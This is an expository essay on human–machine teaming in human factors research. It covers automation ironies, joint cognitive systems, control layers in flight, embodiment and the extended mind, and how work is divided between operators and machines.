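# Mutual preservation and fusion in human–machine teaming: where research on joint cognitive systems draws the line between operator and tool

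## Operators, machines and the joint system they form

Human–machine teaming is work that people and machines do together, such as flying an airliner, running a chemical plant or directing air traffic. Most research on it belongs to human factors, the discipline of fitting equipment and tasks to people. The operator is the person or team responsible for controlling a process with the help of machines. Automation is the use of a machine to do something that a person did or could do, including giving advice. Human factors researchers have asked since the 1950s how to divide work between people and machines. Since the 1980s, some have argued that the proper unit of study is the operator and machine together, which they call a joint cognitive system.

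In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge describes an automated plant where managers had to stay overnight because otherwise the operators would turn off the automatic control and run the process by hand. The operators' job was to watch the plant, understand it and take over if it failed. Bainbridge does not record the operators' reasons, but she connects the story with skill. An operator who controls the process by hand knows that he can take over when he must, whereas one who only watches has a very boring and very responsible job, with no chance to build or keep the skills it requires.

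One response to this problem, called mutual preservation here, is to divide the roles so that the operator's competence and the machine's contribution both stay in working order, for instance by scheduling some manual control into every shift. Another, called fusion here, is to treat or build operator and machine as one unit and judge it by what the pair achieves. These are labels for two design tendencies, not established terms in the field, and "fusion" covers several ideas that need separating. A designer can follow both tendencies at once. They conflict when the pair performs best today if the machine does nearly everything, but the operator needs to do more of the work to still be skilled next year.

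### Supervisory control and Three Mile Island

In supervisory control, a controller turns the valve or holds the aircraft level, while the operator sets its targets, watches the results and steps in when something goes wrong. *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and autonomous, automated, and manual control systems* (Lundberg and Johansson, 2020) follows earlier work in describing control as the use of one process to control another. The operator's planning and acting make up the controlling process, and the chemical reaction or the air traffic is the process under control. A layer of automation sits between them. It may only highlight objects in a video picture, it may take part in decisions, or it may limit what the operator can see and do until the system runs partly or wholly alone.

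Real control rooms seldom have a single layer of automation. Lundberg and Johansson describe rooms where automation has accumulated piece by piece, in separate systems that do not always exchange data. A new tool can give the operator more to look at. For example, software that detects conflicts between aircraft adds a window showing the time and distance to each conflict, but the earlier displays remain, and the controller has to choose quickly among them all.

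Automation also changes the skills operators need. In *Cognitive Technologies*, a 1985 article on decision aids, David Woods, then at the Westinghouse research centre in Pittsburgh, wrote that control automation had moved the human role away from the perceptual and motor skills of manual control and towards monitoring, planning and managing faults.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, is the standard example of how this can go wrong. Cooling water escaped through a relief valve that had stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received its signal to close, and the crew took it to mean that the valve was shut. Believing that the system held too much water, they cut back the emergency supply that the plant had started automatically, and part of the reactor core melted. The crew had many instruments and the authority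 to intervene, but they misunderstood what the plant was doing.

Cognitive systems engineering was first proposed in the 1970s, and Erik Hollnagel and Woods set out the approach in a 1983 paper. Baxter's (2011) handbook entry, *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, gives the accident as an example of one of the problems behind the approach, the inadequate way in which organisations were deploying new technology. Large-scale computerisation was also making systems more complex, and the available models were too simple, since most were linear and some treated people merely as processors of information. In a paper on self-reference and the control of complex systems, Hollnagel and Lind argued that neither control theory nor human factors could offer workable solutions to the problems this complexity raised.

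Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, however, traces the field's principles partly to European studies of human–machine systems in the decade before the 1979 accident. Much of that work took place at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979* (2001) covers two field studies of professional operators and the laboratory's experience with a prototype digital console in a nuclear research reactor, among other work.

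Sanderson reports that, after the accident, Hollnagel and two Risø colleagues were working with event reports, interviews after incidents and recordings from training simulators. In their method, published in 1981, they arranged the records of each event into a single account, for example along a timeline, and then redescribed it in general terms, such as the strategy an operator used to gather information. They compared many such cases and finally removed the details of the particular plant. This produced a description of competent performance that an engineer could apply in another setting to predict what a new display or training programme would require of its users.

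### Cognitive systems and co-agency

In *Cognitive systems engineering*, first published in 1983, Hollnagel and Woods (1999) define a cognitive system as an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and modify its actions. A person easily fits this definition, and some machines may. They add that operators work with a mental model of the machine, and that every machine embodies an "image" of its operator. The image is a metaphor for the assumptions designers build into the machine about what the user will know, notice and want to do. On this account, good design matches those assumptions to how users think, as well as fitting the physical controls to their hands.

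Their later definition is wider. The 2005 book that set out the theory in full, reviewed by Bade (2008) in *Cognitive systems*, defines a cognitive system as one that can change its behaviour on the basis of experience to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends". Entropy is disorder, so this means roughly that the system keeps things in order. Baxter puts it more plainly, saying that a cognitive system can control what it does. Most living organisms then qualify, as do some machines and whole organisations. The definition now emphasises what a system can control rather than what it knows, so the analyst doesn't have to decide whether a machine "knows" anything.

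The 2005 definition that Sanderson reports describes a joint cognitive system as a cognitive system combined with at least one other cognitive system, or with objects or rules that it uses in its work. A person alone is a cognitive system but not a joint one. By this definition, a person using any artefact, even a pencil, forms a joint cognitive system with it, and two people working together also form one. Baxter explains that in practice the field concentrates on systems where getting a response takes more than a simple action, the artefact is partly unpredictable, or events unfold at a pace the user does not set. The boundary of such a system depends on the purpose of the analysis.

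Hollnagel and Woods say that co-agency, rather than interaction, characterises a joint cognitive system. Co-agency means that the person and the machine act on the process together, and the analyst starts from what the pair does and why. The term "interaction" suggests two separate parties that could be studied one at a time, followed by the link between them.

Woods's 1985 article shows that the difference has practical consequences. He imagined a computer consultant like the expert systems then being built. The user starts a session, the machine controls the gathering of data and offers a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. A designer who thinks in terms of interaction will make data entry convenient and look for ways to win the user's acceptance. Woods instead considered the user and machine as a whole, and found that the user's job was to feed the machine data and filter out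 its bad answers. The user is responsible for the outcome but in practice can only accept or reject the machine's solution, and so may end up rejecting everything or ceasing to decide at all.

Woods quoted a complaint about chip-design software that lays out a circuit but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer must place them without knowing why the program put the other parts where it did, and so has to think through the whole problem from the beginning. The program may have done nearly all the wiring and still have contributed very little to the joint work. Woods therefore proposed calling a system effective only when the person and machine together perform better than either could alone. He warned that a badly coupled pair might do worse than the machine by itself.

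Treating an operator and a machine as one unit can blur who was in control at a given moment. Lundberg and Johansson accept Hollnagel and Woods's argument that only the joint view explains a system's performance, but they still mark on a timeline the points at which an operator can perceive, decide and act.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's paper, published in the same year as Hollnagel and Woods's, remains the clearest statement of why a capable machine can leave its operator in a worse position. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Her argument concerns systems in which a person must take over in abnormal conditions.

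Bainbridge described a designer who considers the operator unreliable and inefficient and wants to remove him. Designers make mistakes too, and she held that their errors can be a major source of operating problems, though she admitted that people who had data on this were reluctant to publish them. The designer automates every task he can work out how to automate. The operator keeps the remaining tasks, whether or not they suit a person or belong together, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them.

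The operator's main remaining duties are monitoring and takeover. Monitoring is hard to sustain. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments, going back to Norman Mackworth's work of 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

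Bainbridge called the task of monitoring an automatic controller impossible. The owner installed the controller because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator must check that it does the job properly. A computer applies its rules faster than a person can follow and considers more factors, so nobody can verify its decisions step by step in real time. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was too poor for the task itself, it is unclear why it should be good enough to assess the computer's decisions.

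Loss of practice matters when an operator has to take over manual control. When experienced process operators move a plant to a new output level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Inexperienced operators overshoot, and the output swings around the target. Manual skill deteriorates without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now perform like a beginner. He may make the output swing and be unable to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or his own clumsy correction. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because a plant that needs manual intervention probably has something wrong with it.

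Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people retrieve best what they use often. Bainbridge thought that people develop working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. She reported a concern that the automated systems of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An operator also needs time to form a current picture of the plant. She noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who must take over from an automatic system within seconds does not have that time.

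She concludes that automation, paradoxically, leaves the operator with a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. The problem gets worse as the automation improves. Frequent alarms keep operators in practice, so a plant where they rarely have to intervene may require the largest investment in training.

Bainbridge identified most of the limits of this argument herself. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, the plant can shut itself down and nobody needs to take over. Where failure develops within seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, and if engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. The ironies are most serious between these two cases, as with an aircraft in flight, which nobody can simply switch off. For such cases she suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator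 practice if that idea seemed laughable. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so they have to teach general strategies. She also recognized that machine help can improve performance, citing a cockpit simulation in which control was better with the autopilot, although manual control had been better in a simpler task with a single control loop. Her short theoretical paper could not settle the empirical questions of how quickly skills fade and how badly monitoring fails.

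Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, add a case that Bainbridge did not discuss. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her idea of irony from automation to training, procedures and design. In their account, software meant to smooth out the differences between the MAX and earlier 737s pushed the aircraft into a dive. The manufacturer had insisted that pilots moving over from earlier models needed no extra training. The first crew did not know that the software existed, and Boeing described it to airlines after that crash. Unlike Bainbridge's operators, who lose a competence they once had, these pilots never had the chance to acquire it, and more hand-flying on the older model would not have taught them what the new software did.

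### Situation awareness

Situation awareness became the widely adopted measurable counterpart to Bainbridge's "feel for what the process is doing". The American researcher Mica Endsley defined it at three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements, such as a falling pressure reading. Level 2 is understanding what they mean together, for instance that coolant is leaking. Level 3 is projecting what will happen next, such as how soon the core will lose its cover of water. Each level builds on the one before, but good perception does not guarantee understanding or projection. At Three Mile Island, the crew could read the light and the water level but failed largely at level 2.

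Endsley also devised the best-known way to measure situation awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). While a participant flies a simulated aircraft or runs a simulated plant, the experimenter freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays and asks questions at all three levels of awareness. In an air traffic control simulation, the experimenter might ask which aircraft are in the participant's sector, which of them are off their cleared route, and which two will come into conflict if nobody acts. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record and scores each kind of question by the share answered correctly. This avoids relying on participants' opinions of their own awareness, which cannot account for events they do not know they missed.

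SAGAT requires a simulation that can be paused, and the pauses might disturb what is being studied. Endsley tested for this in the 1990s and found no sign that the freezes changed how participants behaved. Research on joint systems raises a more basic objection. *Interdependence Analysis in collaborative robot applications from a joint cognitive functional perspective* raises theoretical concerns about traditional situation awareness and favors locating cognition in the work system as a whole. On that view, blanking the screens is a strange way to test awareness because it removes part of the system whose awareness is in question. An operator who knows exactly where to look may score poorly and still control the process well. SAGAT is more defensible as a measure of what the operator personally has in mind, which is what matters when the displays are wrong or time is short.

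### Schools of thought

An older division underlies this objection. Engineering psychology studies the person as a processor of information with measurable limits. Its researchers ask which functions to give to people and which to machines, and how to present information so that those limits do less harm. Cognitive systems engineering began as a reaction to that tradition and itself split into two lines. Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues at Risø analysed the structure of the controlled system, from its physical parts up to the purposes they serve, so that displays could show operators what constrains the process. Hollnagel and Woods studied control as a continuing activity in which people and machines keep a process within bounds.

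Members of the last school sometimes criticize the first harshly. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that human factors has treated people as unreliable components since its beginnings, and that people actually keep imperfectly designed systems running by varying what they do. Theirs is the account of one side in the dispute. Norros and Salo (2009), in *Design of joint systems*, point out that the unity of human and technology is not a recent discovery, and ask why the idea has become so appealing.

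Lundberg and Johansson think the two lines of cognitive systems engineering have more similarities than differences, and they give a practical reason for combining them. An operator sometimes steers a process actively and sometimes works inside a structure that largely determines what happens. Often the work involves some of both, which they compare to taking a canoe down a series of rapids.

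## Where the joint system ends, and three meanings of fusion

If any person using any artefact forms a joint cognitive system, an analyst has to decide where a particular system ends. *Joint Cognitive Systems* (Hollnagel and Woods, 2005) defines the boundary by function rather than physical structure. A tightrope walker's pole, for example, is part of the system because it helps her control her balance, not because she is holding it.

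In practice, they put a part inside the boundary if it matters to keeping control and the system can control it. Weather matters a great deal to a flight, but no crew can control it, so it stays in the environment. Because the boundary depends on the purpose of the analysis, Baxter advises making it explicit.

The Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 2* (2022) applies the idea to an airliner. An analyst studying how pilots work with one another and with their aircraft draws the boundary around the aircraft and treats everything outside it as environment. Studying the text messages that pilots and air traffic controllers exchange by data link requires a wider boundary.

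The definition is also recursive, so a joint system can be part of a larger joint system. A pilot holding a heading by hand forms one unit with the flight controls, and that unit controls the heading. With the second pilot, who watches the instruments and handles the radio, the unit controls the whole flight. The airline's dispatchers plan routes and fuel for many such flights, so for them each flight is one part of a system that controls a schedule. Air traffic controllers handle the same flight as part of a system that keeps aircraft apart. Each wider unit controls a different process from the narrower one, so it is not simply a bigger version of it.

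The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) divides the American airspace into controllers, airline dispatchers and managers, pilots with their aircraft systems, and automation on the ground. None of these divisions marks the true boundary of the system. In *Distributed Cognition in Flight Operations*, Harris (2013) reproduces Hollnagel's diagram of the possible boundaries as nested layers around an airliner, and comments that choosing a unit limits what one examines but does not set the ultimate limits of the system.

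### Free flight

A boundary can also move while the people and equipment stay where they are. In managed flight, aircraft follow fixed airways and a controller on the ground is responsible for keeping them a safe distance apart. Free flight is a proposal that gained momentum in the United States from the mid-1990s. Aircraft would spread out over flexible routes, with electronic alert zones around them, and pilots would take on more of that responsibility.

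Human factors concerns had mostly centred on how this would affect pilots. In *Flight decks and free flight* (2007), Hollnagel objected that the change would do more than add to their work. He expected it to alter the structure of work in the air and on the ground, and concluded that the boundaries of the joint systems and the demands of control would both change considerably. He argued that researchers needed to understand those changes before studying pilots' performance.

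Suppose two aircraft are converging. In managed flight, the controller sees both, decides which should turn and gives the instruction. An analyst studying separation would put the controller, the radar display and the radio at the centre of the unit of analysis, with the two crews carrying out instructions. For each crew, the other aircraft is mostly part of the environment, because it matters to them but they cannot steer it and the controller is dealing with it.

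In free flight, the crews have to detect the conflict on their own displays and settle who turns. Each crew's decision depends on what the other is about to do, so the joint system has to include both cockpits and the equipment that links them. The controller moves towards the edge of that system, perhaps watching or waiting to step in. The system's boundary changes in this way even though the aircraft may differ from the old ones only in a display.

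If Hollnagel is right, a simulator study that measures one pilot's workload with a new traffic display examines only part of the system that keeps aircraft apart. However, his argument is a forecast from theory and isn't based on measurements of free flight in operation.

### Four layers of control

A boundary identifies who and what is involved, but not which of them controls what. To analyze control, Hollnagel developed the Extended Control Model, which describes it as four loops running at the same time. In each loop, the current understanding of the situation leads to an action. The action and outside disturbances change the process, and feedback from the process revises the understanding. The loops differ in what they control and in their time horizons. The last column below gives an ordinary example, a flight with the autopilot holding a selected heading.

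| Layer | What it controls | Example in flight | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | The goals | Choosing the airport to land at | The crew |
| Monitoring | The plan for reaching the goals | Checking route, weather and fuel | The crew, with computer support |
| Regulating | The specific values that carry out the plan | Setting a new heading | The crew |
| Tracking | Moment-to-moment corrections | Moving the control surfaces | The autopilot |

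Each layer sets targets for the layers below it and receives feedback from them. The allocation can change during a flight. If the crew let the flight management computer steer a programmed route, the computer takes over much of the regulating too, while the crew still choose the destination. The question "Who is in control?" can therefore have four answers at once, one for each layer. A crew that has handed over tracking still does the targeting, but can do it well only if it gets enough information from the lower layers to tell when a goal has become unrealistic.

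In *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026) used the model to study professional airline crews in a full-flight research simulator. Twelve crews flew a Boeing 747 scenario in which a change in the wind made them abandon the landing and climb, the autopilot stopped following the heading they had set, and a bird strike then disabled one engine and left two more surging until the crew reduced thrust. Ten crews flew an Airbus A330 out of Amsterdam and faced an overheating engine, a lightning strike that disrupted the automatic thrust control in a way no manual describes, and bad weather approaching the airport they had just left.

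The researchers used video recordings to assign the crews' activities to the layers. Three industry experts separately scored the crews on the share of desirable actions they carried out. The detailed comparisons cover nine crews from each experiment.

The 747 crew that scored highest on handling the damaged engines (71 per cent) assessed the problem, acted, checked the result, acted again and then reviewed what they had done. Another crew discussed the engines at length without reaching a decision and scored 29 per cent. The lowest-scoring crew (14 per cent) acted at once with little checking, then turned early towards the runway, which left too little time for anything else. The better crews generally moved regularly between layers, changing the plan in response to readings at the controls and carrying out decisions about the plan at the controls.

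In the A330 scenario, four crews gathered information early, thought about the longer term and diverted to Brussels. The others headed back to Amsterdam. Some had become absorbed in the engines and the descent, and some had decided quickly on little more than the Amsterdam weather. One of these crews tried twice to land there and then went to Brussels after all. In the five minutes after deciding to abandon the flight, direct actions made up 48 per cent of activity in crews that landed at Amsterdam and 24 per cent in those that landed at Brussels, and planning made up the rest.

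The experts also gave the four early diverters higher scores for anticipation, but one of the six items in that score credited crews for not landing at Amsterdam. Without it, the four crews achieved three to five of the five remaining items and the other crews two or three, so the gap shrinks and two crews tie. The researchers also refined the layers as they went, dividing planning into short-term and long-term, and they reported no statistical test of the match between their classifications and the experts' scores. The patterns are plausible but need testing on new crews.

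The study is more persuasive as a way of describing who holds which kind of control. One 747 crew had switched the autopilot off before it failed. They later switched it back on to free themselves for planning, and checked that it was working. Two other crews disconnected it when it failed and never reconsidered. A record of autopilot use would show only that some crews flew by hand for longer. The layers also show that the first crew was still deciding whether they or the autopilot should do the tracking, while the other two were not.

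### Tools people act through and tools people read

The American philosopher Don Ihde considered the line between person and machine in terms of experience. In what he called an embodiment relation, a person perceives the world through an artefact and largely stops noticing the artefact itself. In a hermeneutic, or interpretive, relation, the person looks at the artefact and reads information about the world from it.

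Bade reports that Hollnagel and Woods made this a design goal. They wanted artefacts to amplify what the operator can do, not to interpret the process for the operator. An operator who relies on the machine's interpretation experiences a machine with the process somewhere inside it, rather than the process through the machine. The operator's understanding may then be shallow and tied to how the display presents things. Hollnagel and Woods thought this more likely as interfaces became more advanced.

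A blind person's cane is the standard case of embodiment. A practised user feels the kerb at the tip of the cane and pays no attention to the pressure in the palm. Ihde also counted the hammer as embodied, although his definition concerns perception and a hammer is mainly for acting on things. Brey (2000), in *Technology and Embodiment in Ihde and Merleau-Ponty*, allows that a carpenter does feel something of the surface through the hammer, but finds other examples harder to reconcile with the definition. A driver, for instance, knows without measuring whether the car will fit through a gap, but does not feel the gateposts through the bodywork.

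Brey's solution draws on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, whose work Ihde also partly used. People have a body schema, an immediate sense of where their limbs are and what they can do with them. Learning to handle an object can extend that schema to include the object. A beginner at the typewriter experiences each key as a separate object, but a skilled typist doesn't look for the keys because the keyboard has become part of the space in which the hands move. Brey therefore distinguishes perceptual embodiment, as with the cane, from motor embodiment, as with the typewriter, and notes that many artefacts involve both. On this account, the hammer is an ordinary case of motor embodiment that also involves some perception.

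An autopilot display falls on the other side. The pilot has to work out what the aircraft will do from a selected heading and an abbreviation for the active mode. Practice makes this faster, just as a fluent reader stops noticing individual letters, but the display still shows only what its designers chose to encode. The valve light at Three Mile Island looked the same whether the valve had shut or stuck open, whereas a cane striking a kerb cannot feel like one on open pavement.

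Embodiment is not the better relation for every purpose, however. Harris describes how early jet airliners displayed raw data such as fuel quantity and fuel flow, which pilots had to convert in their heads into the distance they could still fly. Modern systems can do the conversion, which reduces both mental work and opportunities for error. Pilots cannot feel remaining range through a lever, so a person or a machine has to calculate it. Hollnagel and Woods's warning does support giving the pilot a way to check the calculation.

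They connect the contrast with one between a tool, which extends what its user can do, and a prosthesis, which does the task for the user. Bade pairs tools with embodiment and prostheses with the hermeneutic relation, but not all the examples fit. A hammer is an embodied tool, as expected. The blind person's cane, though, partly replaces sight and is still the textbook example of embodiment, and the same holds for a hearing aid. The autopilot display is hermeneutic, but the autopilot itself does the flying and so comes closest to a prosthesis.

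The embodiment distinction concerns where the user's attention goes, while the prosthesis distinction concerns who does the work. Mutual preservation depends more on who does the work, because an operator with a prosthesis for a skill he still has may stop practising that skill, regardless of how good the display is.

### Three senses of fusion

"Fusion" can mean three things. Analytical fusion means treating the operator and machine as one unit when explaining performance. Experiential fusion occurs when a person stops noticing the tool while using it. Physical fusion is a direct connection between body and device, as in a brain–computer interface, which turns brain signals into commands for a cursor or robotic arm.

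Analytical fusion does not imply either of the other two kinds. A controller and two crews form one unit in the study of aircraft separation, but they are miles apart, connected by radio, and aware of the equipment and of one another. By Hollnagel and Woods's definition, a beginner hunting for the keys on a typewriter also forms a joint cognitive system with it, even though the machine takes up all his attention.

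Experiential and physical fusion also do not require each other. The hammer recedes from the carpenter's attention, although he can put it down at any moment. Someone learning to use a brain–computer interface may have to concentrate hard on it despite the direct connection. A cardiac pacemaker sits inside the body and its wearer may forget about it for weeks, but this is not embodiment in Ihde's sense, because he neither perceives nor acts through it. A steering wheel that applies guiding forces to the driver's hands is one intermediate case.

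The distinction matters in design because each sense of fusion needs its own evidence. Suppose investigators can explain a series of accidents only by studying the pilots and autopilot together. That is a good argument for analytical fusion, but no reason to make the autopilot less noticeable. If the pilots had lost track of what the autopilot was doing, the remedy might be to make it more noticeable. That would reduce experiential fusion, even though the analyst would still treat the pilots and autopilot as one system.

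### Does the thinking extend too?

Some researchers go beyond analytical fusion, which requires only that the joint system deserve study as a unit, and hold that the system itself remembers, perceives or reasons. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed the best-known version of this view, distributed cognition, from fieldwork aboard a US Navy ship.

Near land, the navigation team had to fix the ship's position every few minutes. Blomberg (2009), in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, summarises the procedure. Two people sighted landmarks through telescopic instruments and telephoned the bearings to a third, who wrote them in a log. A fourth drew the lines of sight on a chart, and the ship lay where the lines crossed. Each step was trivial for the person who performed it, but together the steps computed the ship's position. Hutchins called the whole a cognitive system and insisted that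 he meant it literally when he called its log a memory.

*What Is a Cognitive System?* (Lintern, 2007) uses army ants to illustrate how a group can have an ability that none of its members has. The ants raid in a different direction each day, turning by about 22.5 degrees, so after 16 raids they have covered the full circle around their camp and move on. Each ant lays scent trails and responds to the trails of others, but none has a plan of the overall pattern.

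Hutchins applied the same approach to aircraft. In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, he argues that the flight deck as a whole is a cognitive system and that design decisions change how information moves through it. In an example from Harris, the weather radar shows a storm ahead, the first officer starts looking for another route, and the captain learns without being told that a change of course is coming, from what the first officer is doing. An analyst who examined each pilot's knowledge separately could miss how the crew came to respond.

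The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers reached a related position in "The Extended Mind" (1998). Their parity principle holds that a process outside the head is part of thinking if it would count as part of thinking inside the head. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up an address in his notebook as others would recall it. They argue that if the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, its location should not matter.

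The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa disagree. They accept that a navigation team and its instruments carry out a computation, but deny that every computation is cognition. They think cognition has a distinguishing mark that, as a matter of empirical fact, only processes inside brains have. They also object to the common inference that a notebook is part of someone's thinking because it constantly affects that thinking. The disagreement is about whether the role a process plays is enough to make it cognitive, or whether it also has to be the right kind of process.

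Blomberg adds that arguments about Otto do not automatically carry over to the ship's navigation team. Clark's extended mind still has one person at its centre, with the notebook attached to him, whereas the team has no such centre. Blomberg doubts that these arguments can justify treating organisations as thinkers, and finds that Hutchins's approach rests on a further, contentious claim that such systems have some form of agency of their own. Hutchins's later *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* proposes turning from local examples of the extended mind to the wider cultural setting in which people think.

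Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, thinks none of the available criteria fully succeeds and proposes mutual manipulability. Roughly, something is part of a cognitive process if intervening on it changes the process and intervening on the process changes it. Researchers could then find the boundary by experiment. Hollnagel and Woods's boundary instead depends on the analyst's purpose, so two analysts with different purposes may draw it in different places without either being wrong.

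*Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems* (2021) tested whether a person and a tool form an extended cognitive system. Nineteen participants judged whether they could pass through openings of various widths, either by sight or while blindfolded, using a rod to probe the opening or a hand-held device that turns distance into vibration. The researchers analysed the movements of person and tool for self-similarity, a statistical pattern in which small fluctuations resemble larger ones, which they took as a sign of a single, well-coordinated system. The pattern was stable with both tools, whatever the width of the opening, and the researchers concluded that a person and a tool together can count as an extended cognitive system.

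The finding fits experiential fusion well, because we might expect people who explore through a tool to move with it as one. It is weaker evidence against Adams and Aizawa, who can grant that hand and rod form a single moving system and still deny that the rod does any thinking. We can also infer little from it about automation, because neither tool in the experiment acted on its own the way an autopilot does.

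Human factors research can leave the philosophical dispute open. Blomberg cites the philosopher Robert Rupert, who rejects the extended mind but agrees that understanding people's thinking requires studying how they use their surroundings. This point of agreement is enough to justify a joint unit of analysis, since a crew and its autopilot can control a flight together wherever the thinking takes place.

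### What a single unit can hide

Bade, reviewing Hollnagel and Woods's two volumes, raises no objection to the idea of a joint system and recommends it to library science. He also repeats Woods's condition that there is no cooperation "if either you do it all or I do it all", so treating an operator and a machine as one system does not make them cooperate.

Norros and Salo are more critical, though they too favour studying people and technology as a functional unity. They mainly object that Hollnagel and Woods join the human to the technology but leave out the environment. A system's goals concern something in the world, such as a safe landing or a stable reaction, and Norros and Salo found it unclear whether that part of the world belongs to the system. They also object that the boundary depends on the analyst's purpose rather than on the activity and reasons of the people doing the work.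 They propose including the environment and looking for "habits", recurring ways of acting that show what the activity means to the people doing it.

Recursion is a partial reply, because an analyst who has left out something important can widen the boundary and start again. But the complaint about reasons remains, since the analyst still chooses the wider boundary. For example, an investigator might define the unit as a crew's handling of an engine, while the crew were preoccupied with reaching the runway before a storm.

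Lintern values the idea of joint systems but objects to Hollnagel and Woods describing machines as possible team players. He thinks this suggests that people and machines have the same kind of intentions. In Hutchins's account of the ship, by contrast, the instruments support people who direct the work. Lintern fears that engineers will take talk of machine team-mates as permission to automate every critical function and leave people a marginal role.

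Treating people and artefacts equally has its uses, however. Adriaensen, Patriarca and colleagues (2019), in *A socio-technical analysis of functional properties in a joint cognitive system*, modelled the cockpit of a DC-9, an early jet airliner, and deliberately counted its instruments and other artefacts as agents. This let them follow information as it changed form, for instance from something heard to something seen, even after it left a pilot's head. An "agent" in such a model is whatever performs a function, and the word does not imply intentions. Hollnagel and Woods are similarly cautious in a passage that Bade quotes, saying that cognitive systems appear to have a purpose and that in practice this is often the purpose of the human part. Lintern's worry about how engineers might read the vocabulary is fair, but it does not show that the method is unsound.

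Responsibility is a harder problem, because a finding that "the joint system failed" doesn't identify who must answer for the failure or put it right. Joint analysis does discourage investigators from blaming the nearest person. Woltjer and colleagues, for example, treat misunderstandings of the autopilot as problems of crew and automation together, not as failings of individual pilots. Harris reports Sidney Dekker's suggestion that the question for successful automation is not who has control but how people and machines get along. That may be good advice for designing a display, but crash investigators still have to establish who had control.

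An analyst can use the four layers to record who set the goal, who chose the heading and what moved the control surfaces. But a machine that did the tracking still cannot answer for the result, and the layers cover only what lies inside the system's boundary. An analysis of the 737 MAX crashes that drew this boundary around the crew and the aircraft could describe every input from the pilots and the software and still leave out what Boeing had failed to tell the first crew.

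## Dividing the work between operator and machine

Before an analyst can describe which parts of a flight the crew controls and which the autopilot controls, a designer has to choose that division. Human factors researchers use the term function allocation for deciding which functions the operator performs and which the machine performs. The oldest method compares people with machines, one function at a time. Later methods address how much of each function to automate, and some researchers think the whole question of allocation is poorly framed.

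### Fitts's list

In the summer of 1950, ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University studied the plans for a new American system of air navigation and traffic control. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), proposed a programme of research on the people who would work in the system. They held that the decision to build any piece of equipment ultimately depends on what men and machines should each do.

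To help with that question, they drew up eleven statements. Six list abilities in which people seemed to surpass the machines of the day, including perceiving patterns of light or sound, improvising, exercising judgement, and reasoning inductively, from particular cases to a general rule. The other five list abilities in which machines seemed better, including responding quickly to control signals, repeating routine tasks, computing, and doing many things at once.

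Taken literally, the list implies that each function should go to the operator or the machine, whichever does it better. A machine should therefore calculate where two aircraft will be in ten minutes, while a controller should improvise a way to fit in an aircraft whose pilot has just reported smoke in the cabin. Later writers named the approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

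The Fitts report is more cautious than its reputation suggests. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, point out that it warned against assuming that people could watch over complex automatic machines and take over when the machines broke down. It also said that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some manual skill, and it recommended giving operators active tasks. Bainbridge raised the same concerns three decades later. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected some readers to dispute the view that people are "extremely poor monitors", and thought that experiments could settle the matter.

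### Leftovers, compensation and complementarity

Hollnagel (2023), in *Human factors in control*, calls Fitts's approach the compensatory principle, because the designer compares the capabilities of people and machines and uses the strengths of one to cover the limits of the other. He contrasts it with two other principles. Under the leftover principle, the designer automates as much as possible and leaves the rest to the operator, the practice Bainbridge complained of. Under the complementarity principle, the division of work should keep the operator skilled and in control of the situation.

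The principles can lead designers to assign the same function differently. Suppose that software finds conflicts between aircraft more reliably than controllers do. A designer following the leftover principle gives detection to the software because the software can do it, and leaves controllers the cases it can't handle. Under the compensatory principle, the software detects conflicts because it is better at this, and controllers resolve them for as long as their judgement is better. A designer following the complementarity principle might leave controllers part of the search, because looking for conflicts is one way they learn what the traffic is doing. This might make the work a little slower on an ordinary day, a trade-off that mutual preservation also involves.

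The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that people and machines are complementary and that comparing them is a mistake. He accepted the facts in Fitts's list, but objected that a designer can compare a person with a machine only by describing both in the same terms, and the available terms, such as speed, force and accuracy, come from engineering. Once engineers can describe a function exactly in those terms, they can in principle build a machine for it, and the machine will probably do it better. The comparison therefore leads designers to replace people in one function after another. Jordan considered people and machines complementary because people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible.

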